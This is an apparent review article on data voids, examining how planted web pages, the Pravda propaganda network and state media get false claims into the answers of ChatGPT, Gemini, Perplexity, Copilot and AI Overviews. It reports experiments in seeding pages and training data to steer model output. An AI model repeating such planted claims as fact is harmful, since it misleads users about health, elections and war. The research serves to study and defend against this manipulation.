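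Norocel and Lewandowski (2023), in *Google, data voids, and the dynamics of the politics of exclusion*, looked for data voids about migration in Germany and Sweden after the humanitarian crisis of 2015. For each country, they compiled queries ranging from mainstream to extreme-right vocabulary. They found that Google's reliance on the popularity of sources could put extreme-right sites in top positions, and that platforms where users post their own material offered another way to the top for country-specific queries. Relying on popularity, which is supposed to protect searchers from obscure pages, doesn't protect them from an extremist site with a large following.

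Even a neutral query can lead to antisemitic pages. JTA's *Swedish Jews complain that Google searches are returning anti-Semitic results* reported that the second result for "Jews in Sweden" was a list of prominent Jews compiled by antisemites.

*Algorithmic content selection in Switzerland* (Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues, 2023) tested 28 German queries about COVID and the Holocaust in May and June 2022. Half of the queries signalled an interest in misinformation. For "corona-diktatur" (corona dictatorship) and "corona-lüge" (corona lie), up to 40% of Google's results supported false claims, whereas few results about the Holocaust did. Holocaust denial is decades old, so historians, museums and search companies have had time to respond to it. The wording of the query affected the results, but the browsing history of the software running the searches made little difference.

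Government influence over the press can also affect what a search returns. The German Marshall Fund's *Push and Poll* examined searches in Polish before Poland's 2023 election and found that state-backed media supplied 5.0% of Google's results and 6.9% of Bing's. But for queries such as "German influence" and "election interference" on Google News, they supplied three of the top ten results on average. A voter who relied on those results would have read a good deal of the government's side, though state-backed reporting isn't necessarily false.

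### How often people reach a void

This research shows that voids exist and can mislead people, but it gives little evidence of how often ordinary users meet one. Urman, Makhortykh, Norocel and their colleagues picked queries that seemed likely to cause trouble. Aslett's participants searched about articles the researchers gave them. Sutherland Springs became a standard example because searches about it went wrong, and nobody has counted the breaking news searches that went well. Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, tested 1.4 million queries for Google's own warnings, but these were queries people had shared on social media, which may be quite unlike the ones people type in private.

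It is unclear how many people data voids reach. Golebiewski and boyd believe that most searches that lead to a void are rare, but there are many different ones, and together they could reach a lot of people. EC and colleagues wanted to know what share of people who looked up Sutherland Springs in the first hours saw the Antifa rumour, but couldn't find out because the data weren't public. They instead used Google's published figures on search interest, which show when a query peaked but not how many people made it or what they found. Golebiewski and boyd had better access through Microsoft. When they checked Bing's records for "Harrold-Oklaunion" in February 2018, they found very few searches, most of them probably their own.

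## Can a single page write the answer?

The Overview that recommended eating a small rock every day was based on one joke. Google attributed this to a data void. On that account, the system worked roughly as its designers intended, since it looked for pages on the subject, found one and repeated its content. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter interviewed in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, remembers the answer crediting geologists at Berkeley, which would have made the joke sound well sourced.

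Google treated the answer as an oddity. Before launch, it had tested Overviews on typical queries and had people try to make them fail, but it admitted that testing could not replicate millions of users typing new questions. It also said that some of the new searches seemed designed to produce errors and that many of the screenshots were fake. It then limited the use of satire and forum posts in Overviews, among other changes.

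Measuring how often a single page is enough to determine an answer takes more than one embarrassing example. Researchers have to know exactly which pages exist on a subject, and the surest way to know that is to invent the subject themselves.

### Fifty-six invented claims

Guerra and colleagues at New York University Abu Dhabi, who published their results in October 2026, invented 90 claims. They discarded any that might do harm or add to real controversies, and any that turned out to have real coverage. The remaining 56 covered business, health, law, politics and technology, and included all five types of data void. One claim was that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always painted red, and another was that governments were using 5G towers to move people to the countryside.

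The researchers used ChatGPT to draft one web page for each claim, then checked the drafts. Each page contained made-up names, studies or figures that appeared nowhere else, so the researchers could recognise these details in an answer even if it didn't link to the page. They put 20 pages on an established site, 21 on new sites that Google had indexed, and 15 on obscure new sites that search engines had to find on their own.

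Before publishing anything, the researchers asked ChatGPT about 23 of the claims, when there was no page for it to find. ChatGPT denied 17 and connected the other six with real concepts, though three of those six answers also contained claims with no source.

Twenty-five days after the pages went online, the researchers asked ChatGPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each of the 56 claims in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone, and collected 504 responses. Every question included the invented term or claim, because the researchers assumed that somebody had already told the user about it.

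### How often the page appeared

The page appeared in 156 responses, or 31%. The text linked to it in 144 of these and repeated the page's invented details without a link in five. In the other seven, the page appeared only in the list of sources.

The choice of site mattered most. Pages on the established site appeared in 101 of 180 responses (56%), and pages on the indexed new sites in 55 of 189 (29%). Pages on the obscure sites never appeared, but this reveals little about how the engines assess such pages, because their searches may never have found them. Of the 41 claims on the other sites, 33 reached at least one of their nine responses. The page claiming that green jackets at an AI summit in New Delhi were coordinated political branding appeared in all nine.

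The type of void also made a difference. Adding up the results that Guerra and colleagues give for each claim produces these totals:

| Type of void | Example of an invented claim | Responses in which the page appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | Small aircraft at the Singapore Airshow are always red | 44 of 90 (49%) |
| New term | The "Mandate Skew Index" is the gap between vote share and governing power | 33 of 99 (33%) |
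| Outdated term | "Heart balm actions", once lawsuits over emotional harm, now protect pregnant women's emotional security | 31 of 108 (29%) |
| Another name for a known thing | "Negotiated guilt resolution" is plea bargaining | 29 of 108 (27%) |
| Loaded query | Governments use 5G towers to move people to the countryside | 19 of 99 (19%) |

After controlling for the type of site and the other conditions, the researchers found that only the first and last rows differed reliably from the average. They suggest that breaking news benefits from engines' preference for fresh pages. The 5G page never appeared, even though it was on the established site.

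The three engines had similar overall rates, 33% for Gemini and 30% for each of the others. But Gemini's responses included a page on the established site 78% of the time and one on an indexed new site only 14% of the time, while ChatGPT's figures were 38% and 43%. Gemini searches with Google, whose ranking may favour established sites, but the study didn't test that explanation. The choice of engine may therefore matter a good deal for a particular page.

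Tone had a small effect at most. The page appeared in 34% of responses to excited questions, 31% to neutral ones and 28% to sceptical ones. The study was large enough to rule out a doubling or halving of the odds, but not a smaller effect. Wording may have mattered slightly more. When the researchers added two phrases from the page to each neutral question, the rate rose from 31% to 39%. People who have picked up more of a rumour's wording may be somewhat more likely to get an answer based on the rumour's own page.

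### Writing pages for answer engines

Companies already pay to get their pages into written answers, a practice called generative engine optimisation (GEO) that grew out of search engine optimisation. Guerra and colleagues gave 46 of their pages features that earlier research had linked with more citations, and left those features out of the other ten. The features made no detectable difference, but with only ten pages in the second group, the study could have missed a modest effect.

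Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, reviewed 45 studies and reached a similarly cautious conclusion. The gain of "up to 40%" that advertisers often quote comes from an experiment in which researchers gave the model five pages, and it measures how much of the answer drew on a page the model already had. None of the studies showed that a technique reliably helps answer engines find a page, and in one simulated search system, rewriting pages to attract citations made them harder to retrieve.

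The same review describes an experiment in which models, when pages disagreed, strongly favoured the one that most directly addressed the question, often giving this more weight than signs of credibility such as scientific references. In a data void, a page written about the invented term will nearly always be the most direct match.

### How many answers came with a warning

An answer can mention a page and still tell the reader not to trust it. Guerra and colleagues checked the 149 responses that linked to the page in their text or repeated its details, and found a warning in 40 (26.8%). They counted generously, accepting any nearby expression of doubt, such as "unverified" or "not an official source".

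The other 109 responses passed on the material without any warning, which is about 22% of all 504, or 30% if the obscure sites are left out. The 30% figure is probably the better guide to how engines handle a page they can find. In the other 70% or so of those cases, the engine either left the page out of its text or added some caution, which partly supports the safeguards view. The study can't distinguish pages an engine found and rejected from pages it missed.

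Responses that used the page carried a warning more often when the question was sceptical (41%) than when it was neutral (16%). The page also appeared slightly less often in responses to sceptical questions. Because of both differences, 26 of 168 sceptical questions led to an answer that used the page without a warning, compared with 42 of 168 neutral ones. Asking sceptically seems worthwhile, though it is far from a reliable defence. Gemini warned least often, in 10 of 56 cases, while ChatGPT did so in 15 of 45.

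Some unflagged answers were less misleading than the total suggests. The page about the Mandate Skew Index appeared in seven of nine responses. It is the only page that uses the phrase, so an answer that repeats its definition correctly reports what the inventors meant. A reader would be wrong, though, to think that political scientists use the term. The page that renamed plea bargaining also described something real but added some invented facts. Other cases are harder to excuse. The page about a hair tool that supposedly cured headaches appeared in eight of nine responses.

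### What happens when other pages exist

Nearly all the claims in this study were about topics nobody else had written about, so its results can't show how a single page fares against competition. The one exception was an invented story about acrylic nails attached to the heavily reported Epstein files, and its page appeared in one of nine responses. One claim is weak evidence, but other research also suggests that a single page does poorly against competition.

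Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, tested ten Chinese and American answer engines in March and April 2026. They posted articles about an invented concept, an invented product and a widely discussed opinion topic. Within a week, eight of the ten engines had cited the articles about the concept. To exclude the time engines took to find the articles, the researchers then looked only at responses from the day an engine first cited an article onwards. The engines cited the articles in 62.9% of responses about the concept and 18.8% of those about the opinion topic. They repeated the articles' distinctive details in 32.2% and 3.5% respectively.

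Those averages cover different sets of engines, so comparing each engine with itself is safer. Perplexity cited the concept articles in 37% of responses and the opinion articles in 11%. For Wenxin, from the Chinese search company Baidu, the figures were 64% and 13%. Alibaba's Qwen cited the opinion articles but never the concept ones. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that, with only one topic of each kind, something other than existing coverage could explain the difference.

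That test is weaker evidence of what one page can do because each topic had nine articles. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues varied the number of articles across six invented topics. The topic with one article received 24 citations across the ten engines, and the topic with 20 articles received 128. If the topics were comparable, the first article brought far more citations than each later one did on average. The site also mattered, as in the study by Guerra and colleagues. Even 40 articles on Liu and colleagues' own new website received no citations within a week.

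Liu and colleagues also found that an answer can link to a page without taking much from it. Once ChatGPT had cited the articles about the concept for the first time, it linked to them in 35% of responses but repeated their distinctive details in only 10%. Perplexity never repeated those details, while Grok and ByteDance's Doubao did so more than half the time. Guerra and colleagues identified most of their cases by a link, so some of those answers may have taken less from the page than the overall rate of 31% suggests.

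A page can also keep influencing answers after its author deletes it. Liu and colleagues deleted all their articles after 11 days, and several engines still cited some of them over the next four days.

### Journalists who planted a page

In February 2026, Germain wrote an article for a personal website that ranked technology journalists by skill at eating hot dogs, with Germain first, and cited a South Dakota contest that never took place. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking to people who asked about it. A second article, about police officers who excelled at hula-hooping, worked equally well. When Scientific American's interviewer searched for the subject during the recording, an AI Overview described an invented sergeant in Portland who directed traffic with hoops.

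These tests included AI Overviews, which Guerra and colleagues didn't test. They are otherwise much weaker evidence, because Germain reported successes without saying how many attempts there were, and the articles were on a working journalist's established site. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that Google's data on search interest in the hot dog topic showed a flat line. Almost nobody had asked about it, as with the question about rocks.

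Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, published a rival article ranking herself first, but the engine kept naming Germain as champion. By then there were other pages besides the original article, including blog posts and Germain's BBC report. Germain thinks these extra pages are why the rival article failed, even though the BBC report said the contest was invented. If so, a debunking helped keep the false ranking in place, much as CNN's interview with David Hogg led people to search for "crisis actor".

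Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* describes how Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a skin condition around the eyes called bixonimania and mentioned it in blog posts and at least two mock research papers. One paper said that it was made up and thanked colleagues aboard the Starship Enterprise. Chatbots picked up the disease anyway. An article in a peer-reviewed journal did too, and its citation made the disease look more credible.

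When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbots began with conjunctivitis and allergies, and suggested bixonimania only after the conversation had ruled those out. Common eye complaints are widely covered, so the texts about the invented disease had to compete with many others. The test involved several texts, some of which the chatbots may have learned during training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval or of a single page. It does show that the problem extends to health, where Google says it applies stricter standards.

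### Newer systems and real websites

OpenAI and Google have released newer models since Guerra and colleagues ran their tests. The newer models may be better at detecting when a claim has only one source, so the 2026 percentages may not hold for today's engines.

More recent evidence comes from the US midterm elections. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) describes a test that the broadcaster NPR reported on 30 October. NPR asked ChatGPT about close races for the House of Representatives. In 19 responses, about half of the total, ChatGPT cited websites that looked like local newspapers but each existed to promote one Democratic candidate. When NPR asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed the Democrat, Sean McCann, first and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, a site that had published 16 stories, all about McCann.

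Local politics can have so little coverage that a partisan site becomes a leading source on a real candidate, so nobody had to invent a subject for NPR's test. The test also differs from the planted-page experiments because each site had several pages and NPR doesn't say that the cited claims were false. McCann may well have had the most detailed plan, but a voter who thought the Beacon was a newspaper would have misjudged why its stories were so favourable.

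Journalists can be misled too. In *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, Elliott (2026) describes finishing an investigation for ProPublica and fearing that it had missed something major. The apparent discovery came from a feedback loop between Google's AI answers and a fictional website belonging to a real company. Elliott had the time and training to check the phone numbers listed for a multinational oil storage business, and found that they matched those of a baklava caterer in Houston and a taxi service near Dallas.

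### The missing comparison

None of these tests compared the written answer with an ordinary results page for the same question. Search experts told Germain that such simple tricks no longer fool search engines, but in a true void the planted page might well top the ordinary results too. That isn't safe to assume, because an audit by Kirsten and colleagues, cited by Martinez, found that 53% of the domains cited in AI Overviews were missing from the first ten ordinary results, and 27% from the first hundred. The tests therefore show that one page can determine an answer, but not whether answer engines are easier to fool than search engines or whether their users are more likely to be misled.

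An experiment could settle this. Guerra and colleagues point out that it would have to vary the amount of other material available on the same subject, and that adding false claims about well-covered subjects to the public web raises ethical problems. Researchers could avoid those problems by using a private copy of part of the web. Martinez describes a simulated search system with about 171,000 documents, which shows that this is practical, though a search company could do it on a more realistic scale.

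The researchers would start with a few hundred harmless invented claims and write one page for each. They would randomly vary how many independent, accurate pages accompanied each invented one, from none to perhaps ten, and leave some claims without a page as a control. A search engine and an answer engine would receive the same questions and draw on this same collection. Because the sources they use change from run to run and with small changes of wording, each question would need several versions and repeated trials. Martinez suggests seven or eight repetitions as a starting point.

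For each claim, the researchers would record where the false page ranked, whether the written answer asserted its claim and whether it gave a warning. They would also show volunteers either the list of results or the written answer and ask what they believed afterwards. If both groups were misled equally often, that would support the supply view that the shortage of good pages causes most of the harm. If people who saw the list doubted the claim more often, that would support the lost-cues view. The safeguards view would have support if the answer engine rejected claims from pages that the search engine ranked first, and its readers ended up better informed. The researchers could also vary the number of accurate pages to find how many it takes to stop a false one from determining the answer. Newsrooms and libraries would need to know this before trying to fill a void.

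## Scarce sources or deliberate seeding: Russian propaganda in chatbot answers

Most people who tested chatbots with false pages planted only one or a few at a time, but the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites named after the Russian word for "truth", publishes about 10,000 articles a day. In the spring of 2025, two groups of researchers asked chatbots about false claims from these sites. In *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, NewsGuard (2025) reported that ten chatbots had repeated the claims in a third of their answers, and attributed this to LLM grooming. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov and colleagues put the figure at 5% and attributed it to a shortage of reliable pages.

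### A network with hardly any readers

The Pravda network began in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed it in February 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, a company in Russian-occupied Crimea. A year later NewsGuard counted about 150 sites aimed at 49 countries in dozens of languages. The sites publish no original content, only material copied from Russian state media, officials and pro-Russian influencers.

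Few people read the network's sites. One of the English-language sites had 955 visitors a month, while the state broadcaster RT had an estimated 14.4 million. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, concluded in February 2025 that the network was probably writing for machines, and coined the term "LLM grooming" for this practice. NewsGuard also cites John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told a conference there in January 2025 that "we can actually change worldwide AI" by pushing Russian narratives.

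Dougan's remark shows that Russian propagandists had thought of influencing chatbots, but he is known for a separate set of fake local news sites. The tiny audience is also weak evidence of a plan to influence chatbots, since a contractor paid for output would have little reason to care about readers either.

### How three groups tested the chatbots

NewsGuard put 15 false claims spread by the network to the ten chatbots in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request designed to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 151 repeated the claim, 217 refuted it and 82 did neither. Analysts counted an answer as a repetition even if it also urged caution. One of the claims was that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social media app. He had not, and the app had never been available in Ukraine,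 but six of the ten chatbots gave reasons for the ban when asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?"

Alyukov and colleagues tested four of the same chatbots, ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, on 22 April 2025 with 13 English prompts. Five prompts came from NewsGuard, three covered broad claims that reputable outlets had widely debunked, and five closely followed details found only in the network's own stories, for instance about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. The researchers entered every prompt into each chatbot four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which produced 416 answers. The chatbots confirmed the false claim in 21 answers and linked to the network in 34, but they used such a link to support the claim in only four.

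The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, asked chatbots about the war more generally. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes how the institute put 15 questions about NATO, peace talks, military recruitment, refugees and war crimes to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in five languages. Analysts counted the answers that cited a Russian state-attributed source, a category that includes official ministries, RT and sites with hidden links to the state. They didn't judge whether the answers were true.

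| Audit | Answers | Repeated a false claim | Linked to the Pravda network | Cited any Russian state-attributed source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 450 | 34% | 12% | Not reported |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 416 | 5% | 8% | Not reported |
| Maristany de las Casas | 300 | Not measured | Under 1% | 18% |

### What moves the percentages

The first two audits had similar rates of links to the network. When Alyukov and colleagues used five of NewsGuard's prompts, 14 of 160 answers (9%) linked to it, compared with 12% in NewsGuard's audit.

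NewsGuard disagrees with Alyukov and colleagues about how often chatbots repeat the claims, and there are several possible reasons. NewsGuard included answers with caveats, requests meant to get round safeguards, and six chatbots that they left out. Its report also got a lot of publicity, and companies had some weeks to fix the worst problems before the second test. NewsGuard didn't publish its full set of prompts, so it is hard for others to work out how much each of these contributed.

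The choice of prompts strongly affects the results, even within a single audit. In the test by Alyukov and colleagues, the three broad prompts produced no links to the network in 96 answers, while the five obscure prompts, which followed the network's stories, produced 20 in 160. An audit using only one kind of prompt would have reported either 0% or about 13%. Maristany de las Casas found Russian state-attributed sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% to slanted ones and 24% to requests for material supporting a pro-Russian position. The headline figure of 18% is the average of the three.

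There were also differences between chatbots that averages don't show. Copilot produced almost all of the 34 links to the network that Alyukov and colleagues recorded. It gave 104 of the 416 answers, so nearly a third of its answers must have linked to the network. But Gemini agreed with the network most often, giving 14 of the 21 answers that confirmed a false claim.

An answer can reasonably cite a Russian source. Someone who asks about the main obstacles to peace may want to know Moscow's position, and a link to the Russian foreign ministry shows it well. In a worse case, ChatGPT answered requests for a list of Ukrainian war crimes partly from an RT article reposted by an obscure Azerbaijani site. Readers familiar with RT might not have recognised that site.

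### The same question, a different answer

A chatbot can also give different answers to the same question. Language models often choose among several likely next words, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic lies*, measured this variation in October 2023. Four people each put the same 28 questions about the war to Perplexity, Google's Bard (now Gemini) and Bing Chat (now Copilot). Depending on the chatbot, between 27% and 44% of the 112 answers did not fully match the correct answers the researchers had agreed on beforehand. In the worst case, two people using Bing Chat got answers of different accuracy to 53% of the questions. One person using Bard read that Ukraine had not committed genocide in the Donbas region, while another read that it might have.

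By April 2025 the answers had become more consistent. Alyukov and colleagues found that Gemini's answers differed between runs on whether to support a false claim in 17% of cases on average, compared with 3–4% for the other three chatbots. They caution that their questions also differed from the earlier ones. Results from an audit that asks each question only once still partly reflect random variation.

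The 2023 results also suggest that chatbots may repeat false claims they find in reliable sources, a cause of error that neither side of the dispute emphasises. Sources directly affiliated with the Kremlin made up less than 1% of Perplexity's references, yet more than a third of its answers fell short. Makhortykh and colleagues suggest that a model may repeat a Russian claim from a Reuters article that debunks it and leave out the debunking. Something similar may have happened in 2025, when 17 of the 21 answers that confirmed a false claim had no supporting link to the Pravda network. The shortage of good pages explains the links to the network better than it explains these 17 answers.

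### A void that somebody fills on purpose

Three months after its report, NewsGuard published an explanation much closer to that of its critics. In *AI and Data Voids*, Sadeghi (2025), who edits NewsGuard's work on AI and foreign influence, writes that chatbots are reliable on heavily covered events, such as the Bucha massacre, but make mistakes when there is little credible coverage. One example is Jepp Hansen, a Danish pilot whom Russian state media reported killed in a missile strike in January 2025. The Danish military said it had no such instructor. Before the story, online references to the name were to an obscure 19th-century immigrant to America, so the false story had almost no competition, and several chatbots repeated it.

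Russian propaganda in chatbot answers looks like a result of both data voids and LLM grooming, and the disagreement is partly about definitions. Alyukov and colleagues mostly treat grooming as an attempt to get false material into training data, while NewsGuard also includes attempts to get it into search results. If Copilot finds a Pravda page because nobody else has written on the subject, that is a data void under the first definition and successful grooming by the Pravda network under NewsGuard's.

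Alyukov and colleagues count the absence of links on broad subjects as evidence against grooming. That absence does suggest that the network hasn't overwhelmed the web in general, but it can't show whether anyone is filling voids deliberately, because pages planted for search engines would also surface mainly where reliable outlets don't outrank them. Even if the network copies too indiscriminately to target voids, 10,000 articles a day in dozens of languages will fill many of them.

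Data voids may be most common in small languages. Sadeghi points to tests by the Times of London and a Nordic research group in which chatbots were especially likely to cite Pravda articles in Gaelic and the Nordic languages. Maristany de las Casas found little difference between languages, but tested only English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, all of which have plenty of journalism about Ukraine.

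### Training data and search results

Writers on the Pravda network often conflate training with retrieval. NewsGuard's report first refers to chatbots' "retrieved data" and later explains grooming as saturating training data. Meduza reported in *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) that the articles had entered the training data.

NewsGuard's own examples suggest that chatbots retrieved the false claims from the web rather than learning them in training. One chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025 for the false claim that Ukrainian soldiers had burned an effigy of Trump. NewsGuard published its findings in March, far too soon for a company to have trained a model on the article and released it.

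The other audit can't separate the two routes directly, because each chatbot could decide whether to search the web. But Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), who describe this setup in their *Additional methodological details appendix*, also note there that Copilot, in the mode they used, ran on GPT-4o, the same model as ChatGPT. If the model had learned to favour the network during training, ChatGPT should have linked to it about as often as Copilot, but it hardly ever did. Microsoft may have adjusted its version, but the difference probably comes from how each product searches and which results it keeps.

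The best evidence that propaganda influences models through their training concerns China and has little to do with fake websites. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, searched a public training collection and found that 3.1 million of its Chinese-language documents, or 1.64%, matched media that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. When they trained an open model further on as few as 6,400 such documents, its answers in Chinese were more pro-government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. Further training on general Chinese text had a weaker effect, so the language alone can't explain the result.

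Waight and colleagues also compared commercial models across 37 countries and found that answers in the local language were more favourable to the government where the press was less free. These findings show a shift in tone, but they don't show that a model will repeat a particular lie about a pilot. The extra training also gave the state's articles far more weight than they would have in an ordinary training run.

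Reliable publishers may be adding to the shortage by blocking the crawlers that gather training text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) examined state and public media in a large collection of web pages used for training. Among the English pages from these media, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. A sharp jump began in late 2024, when independent publishers such as public broadcasters started blocking crawlers. Russia supplied 8.26 million of the English state and public media pages, second only to the United States. State and public media made up only 0.19% of all English pages in the collection by 2025, so the overall effect could be small, but it might not be small on a subject that few others cover.

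Li and colleagues also tested retrieval by giving models a country's state media to read before they answered questions about territorial disputes. The answers moved towards that country's claims without anyone having to corrupt the models beforehand.

### What later audits found

The audits of 2026 used newer models and, in one case, many more questions. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes a system that generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news reports about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models. Fewer than 10% of answers agreed with the Kremlin's narratives even when the question came from propaganda, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. The models sometimes cited the Pravda network but cited reliable news far more often.

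Researchers at Demos, a British think tank, tested chatbots on harder material: 50 lurid claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenaries. One claim was that Ukraine used dead soldiers' bodies in meat products. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports that 16.6% of answers endorsed the group's material or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate, while 52% rejected or debunked the claims. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without mentioning that the group was under sanctions. Carl Miller, who worked on the audit, says hundreds of technical details helped the group pass for a genuine charity, which is good evidence that search results were deliberately seeded. OpenAI objected that Demos had used a retired model available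 only to developers, so ChatGPT users may have got better answers.

The Global Disinformation Index, a nonprofit that studies how harmful content makes money, asked chatbots only about data voids. Its paper *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each gave 128 answers and repeated a contested or false claim in about 70% of them. Many of those answers attributed the claim to Russia or questioned it. Among the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% (about a fifth of all its answers) and Mistral in 48% (about a third).

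One question was whether Russia had taken the village of Volnoye, a claim found only on sites aligned with the Russian state. In eight answers, Mistral sometimes stated the capture as fact, sometimes attributed the claim to Russia, with or without a caveat, and sometimes found no evidence for it. Claude repeated the claim but named its Russian sources and said it could find no independent confirmation, so a reader would learn that the claim was poorly sourced.

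The repetition rates rise from under 10% to about 70% as the questions get closer to pure data voids. This pattern fits the supply view, but scarcity can't explain the whole increase because the models and the definitions of repetition also differ. Greene and Shapiro attribute the alarming results of earlier audits mainly to their small scale. But a small sample can make a figure too low as well as too high, so the choice of questions seems a better explanation for the high figures.

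Blocking known propaganda sites doesn't necessarily stop chatbots from repeating their claims. When the Global Disinformation Index made Claude ignore 191 of these sites, they almost vanished from its search results, but it agreed with the claim about as often, in 10 of 34 answers in one condition and 13 in the other. The test was too small to rule out a modest benefit from blocking. Sadeghi reports a similar result from May 2025, when some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated Russian claims from other unreliable sites.

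### Evidence that would settle it

To tell scarcity from seeding, researchers would have to measure them separately. For each false claim, they could count the reliable pages that address it and the pages that the network has published about it. If scarcity alone matters, the number of network pages should make little difference among claims with equally few reliable pages. If volume helps, the claims that the network repeats most should appear in more answers. Volume did seem to help the articles that Liu and colleagues planted, but their invented topics had no reliable pages.

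The network's archive could provide evidence of intent. Researchers could check whether the network publishes more, or sooner, on subjects and in languages where other coverage is thin. If its output simply follows Russian state media, Alyukov and colleagues are probably right that it isn't targeting data voids.

Asking the same questions with web search on and off would help separate the effects of retrieval from those of training. Propastop, an Estonian group that monitors propaganda, helped build a test with search off. According to *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026), models must answer its questions in English, Estonian and Russian without any outside help, and Anthropic's Claude models took six of the top ten places. A more direct experiment would train two copies of a model, one with the Pravda network's pages and one without. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) removed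 the network's sites from its training data, so the copy without them already exists.

None of this would show how many people receive these answers. Alyukov and colleagues want AI companies to publish aggregated data on how people use their chatbots. Until companies do, the ordinary news questions that Greene and Shapiro generated are probably the closest substitute, and those questions produced the least propaganda.

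## Errors that arise in writing the answer

Most of the wrong answers so far began with a bad page, such as a joke, a planted article or a propaganda site. An answer engine can also make mistakes when the pages it retrieves are good, because it writes sentences that appear on none of them. A results page can lead people to false material, but it only shows titles and extracts copied from the pages it lists. When Google said in 2024 that Overviews generally don't make things up, it was referring to this writing step.

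### How good pages lead to bad sentences

Xu and colleagues found an Overview that described Artemis II as a crewed mission that orbits the Moon, but according to a page it cited, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without going into orbit. Another Overview listed AXS as a seller of Coachella festival tickets, though none of the pages it cited mentioned AXS. Both claims are unsupported, but the second may well be true, since the model can also add facts it learned in training.

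The engine may write the answer first and look for matching links afterwards. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) raise this possibility in *Does the Citation Matter?* to explain the findings of their audit of health answers. In one example, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The Overview advised keeping the child awake, but none of the cited pages gave that advice.

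Merging pages into one answer can mislead readers even when each page is clear on its own. ADM+S, an Australian research centre, searched for "15 minute cities versus smart cities control". A 15-minute city is a plan to put shops and services within a short walk of people's homes, which conspiracy theorists describe as a scheme to confine residents. The Overview explained the planning ideas, then said that critics focus on control, "blurring the lines between convenience and surveillance". A list of results would have shown a planner's page and a conspiracy theorist's page separately, but the Overview made their contents read like two sides of a reasonable discussion. Of the Overviews that ADM+S analysed on this topic, 12.5% presented the false claims this way.

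Other errors come from dropping the context that tells a reader how to take a statement. The glue advice was a joke on a forum, but the answer quoted in Fortune (2024) gave it as an instruction to mix about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce. *Google’s AI Is Destroying Search, the Internet, and Your Brain* reports that the horror artist Eduardo Valdés-Hevia found an Overview presenting as real a theory he had made up for a creative project. Chatbots also missed signs that the eye disease bixonimania was invented. Phone numbers are especially easy to misuse, because the digits don't show who published them. According to OECD's *Google AI Overviews Reduce Publisher Traffic and Enable Fraud* (2025), scammers got fake customer service numbers into answers from Google and OpenAI, and defrauded people who called them.

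Answer engines sometimes write an answer when there is nothing to retrieve. In 2025, people discovered that they could type an invented saying into Google, such as "you can't lick a badger twice", add the word "meaning" and get an Overview that explained it. The query is worded as if the saying exists, and a model can construct a plausible meaning from the words alone. A search engine could only have listed pages that didn't match. People shared these examples because they were funny, so the examples don't show how often the error happens. The closest figure to a rate comes from a test that Guerra and colleagues ran before publishing their pages, in which three of ChatGPT's 23 answers contained claims with no source.

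### What 98,020 claims showed

Xu and colleagues did the largest study of these errors in AI Overviews. They took 55,393 queries from Google's daily lists of trending searches in 19 categories and ran each one in a fresh browser with no history. About half the queries were about sport.

An Overview appeared for 13.7% of the searches. Queries phrased as questions produced one 64.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for other queries. The rate was 84% for questions beginning with "how" but below average for political topics. People who ask for an explanation are therefore much more likely to get a written answer than people who type a name.

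Xu and colleagues scored credibility from 0 to 1 by combining expert and public ratings of news sites. Cited domains averaged 0.73, and domains on the first page of ordinary results averaged 0.61. Much of this gap arose because half of the first-page links went to social media and similar platforms, compared with 14% of the citations. Nearly 30% of cited domains were missing from that first page, and these scored slightly higher than the other cited domains.

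Overviews cite more credible sources than a whole page of ordinary results, but perhaps no more credible than the pages people would have opened. People are most likely to click near the top of the page, where the first result was on average more credible than the Overview's sources (0.78 against 0.74), as were the first three. Only 60% of the cited links and 49% of the ordinary ones had credibility scores.

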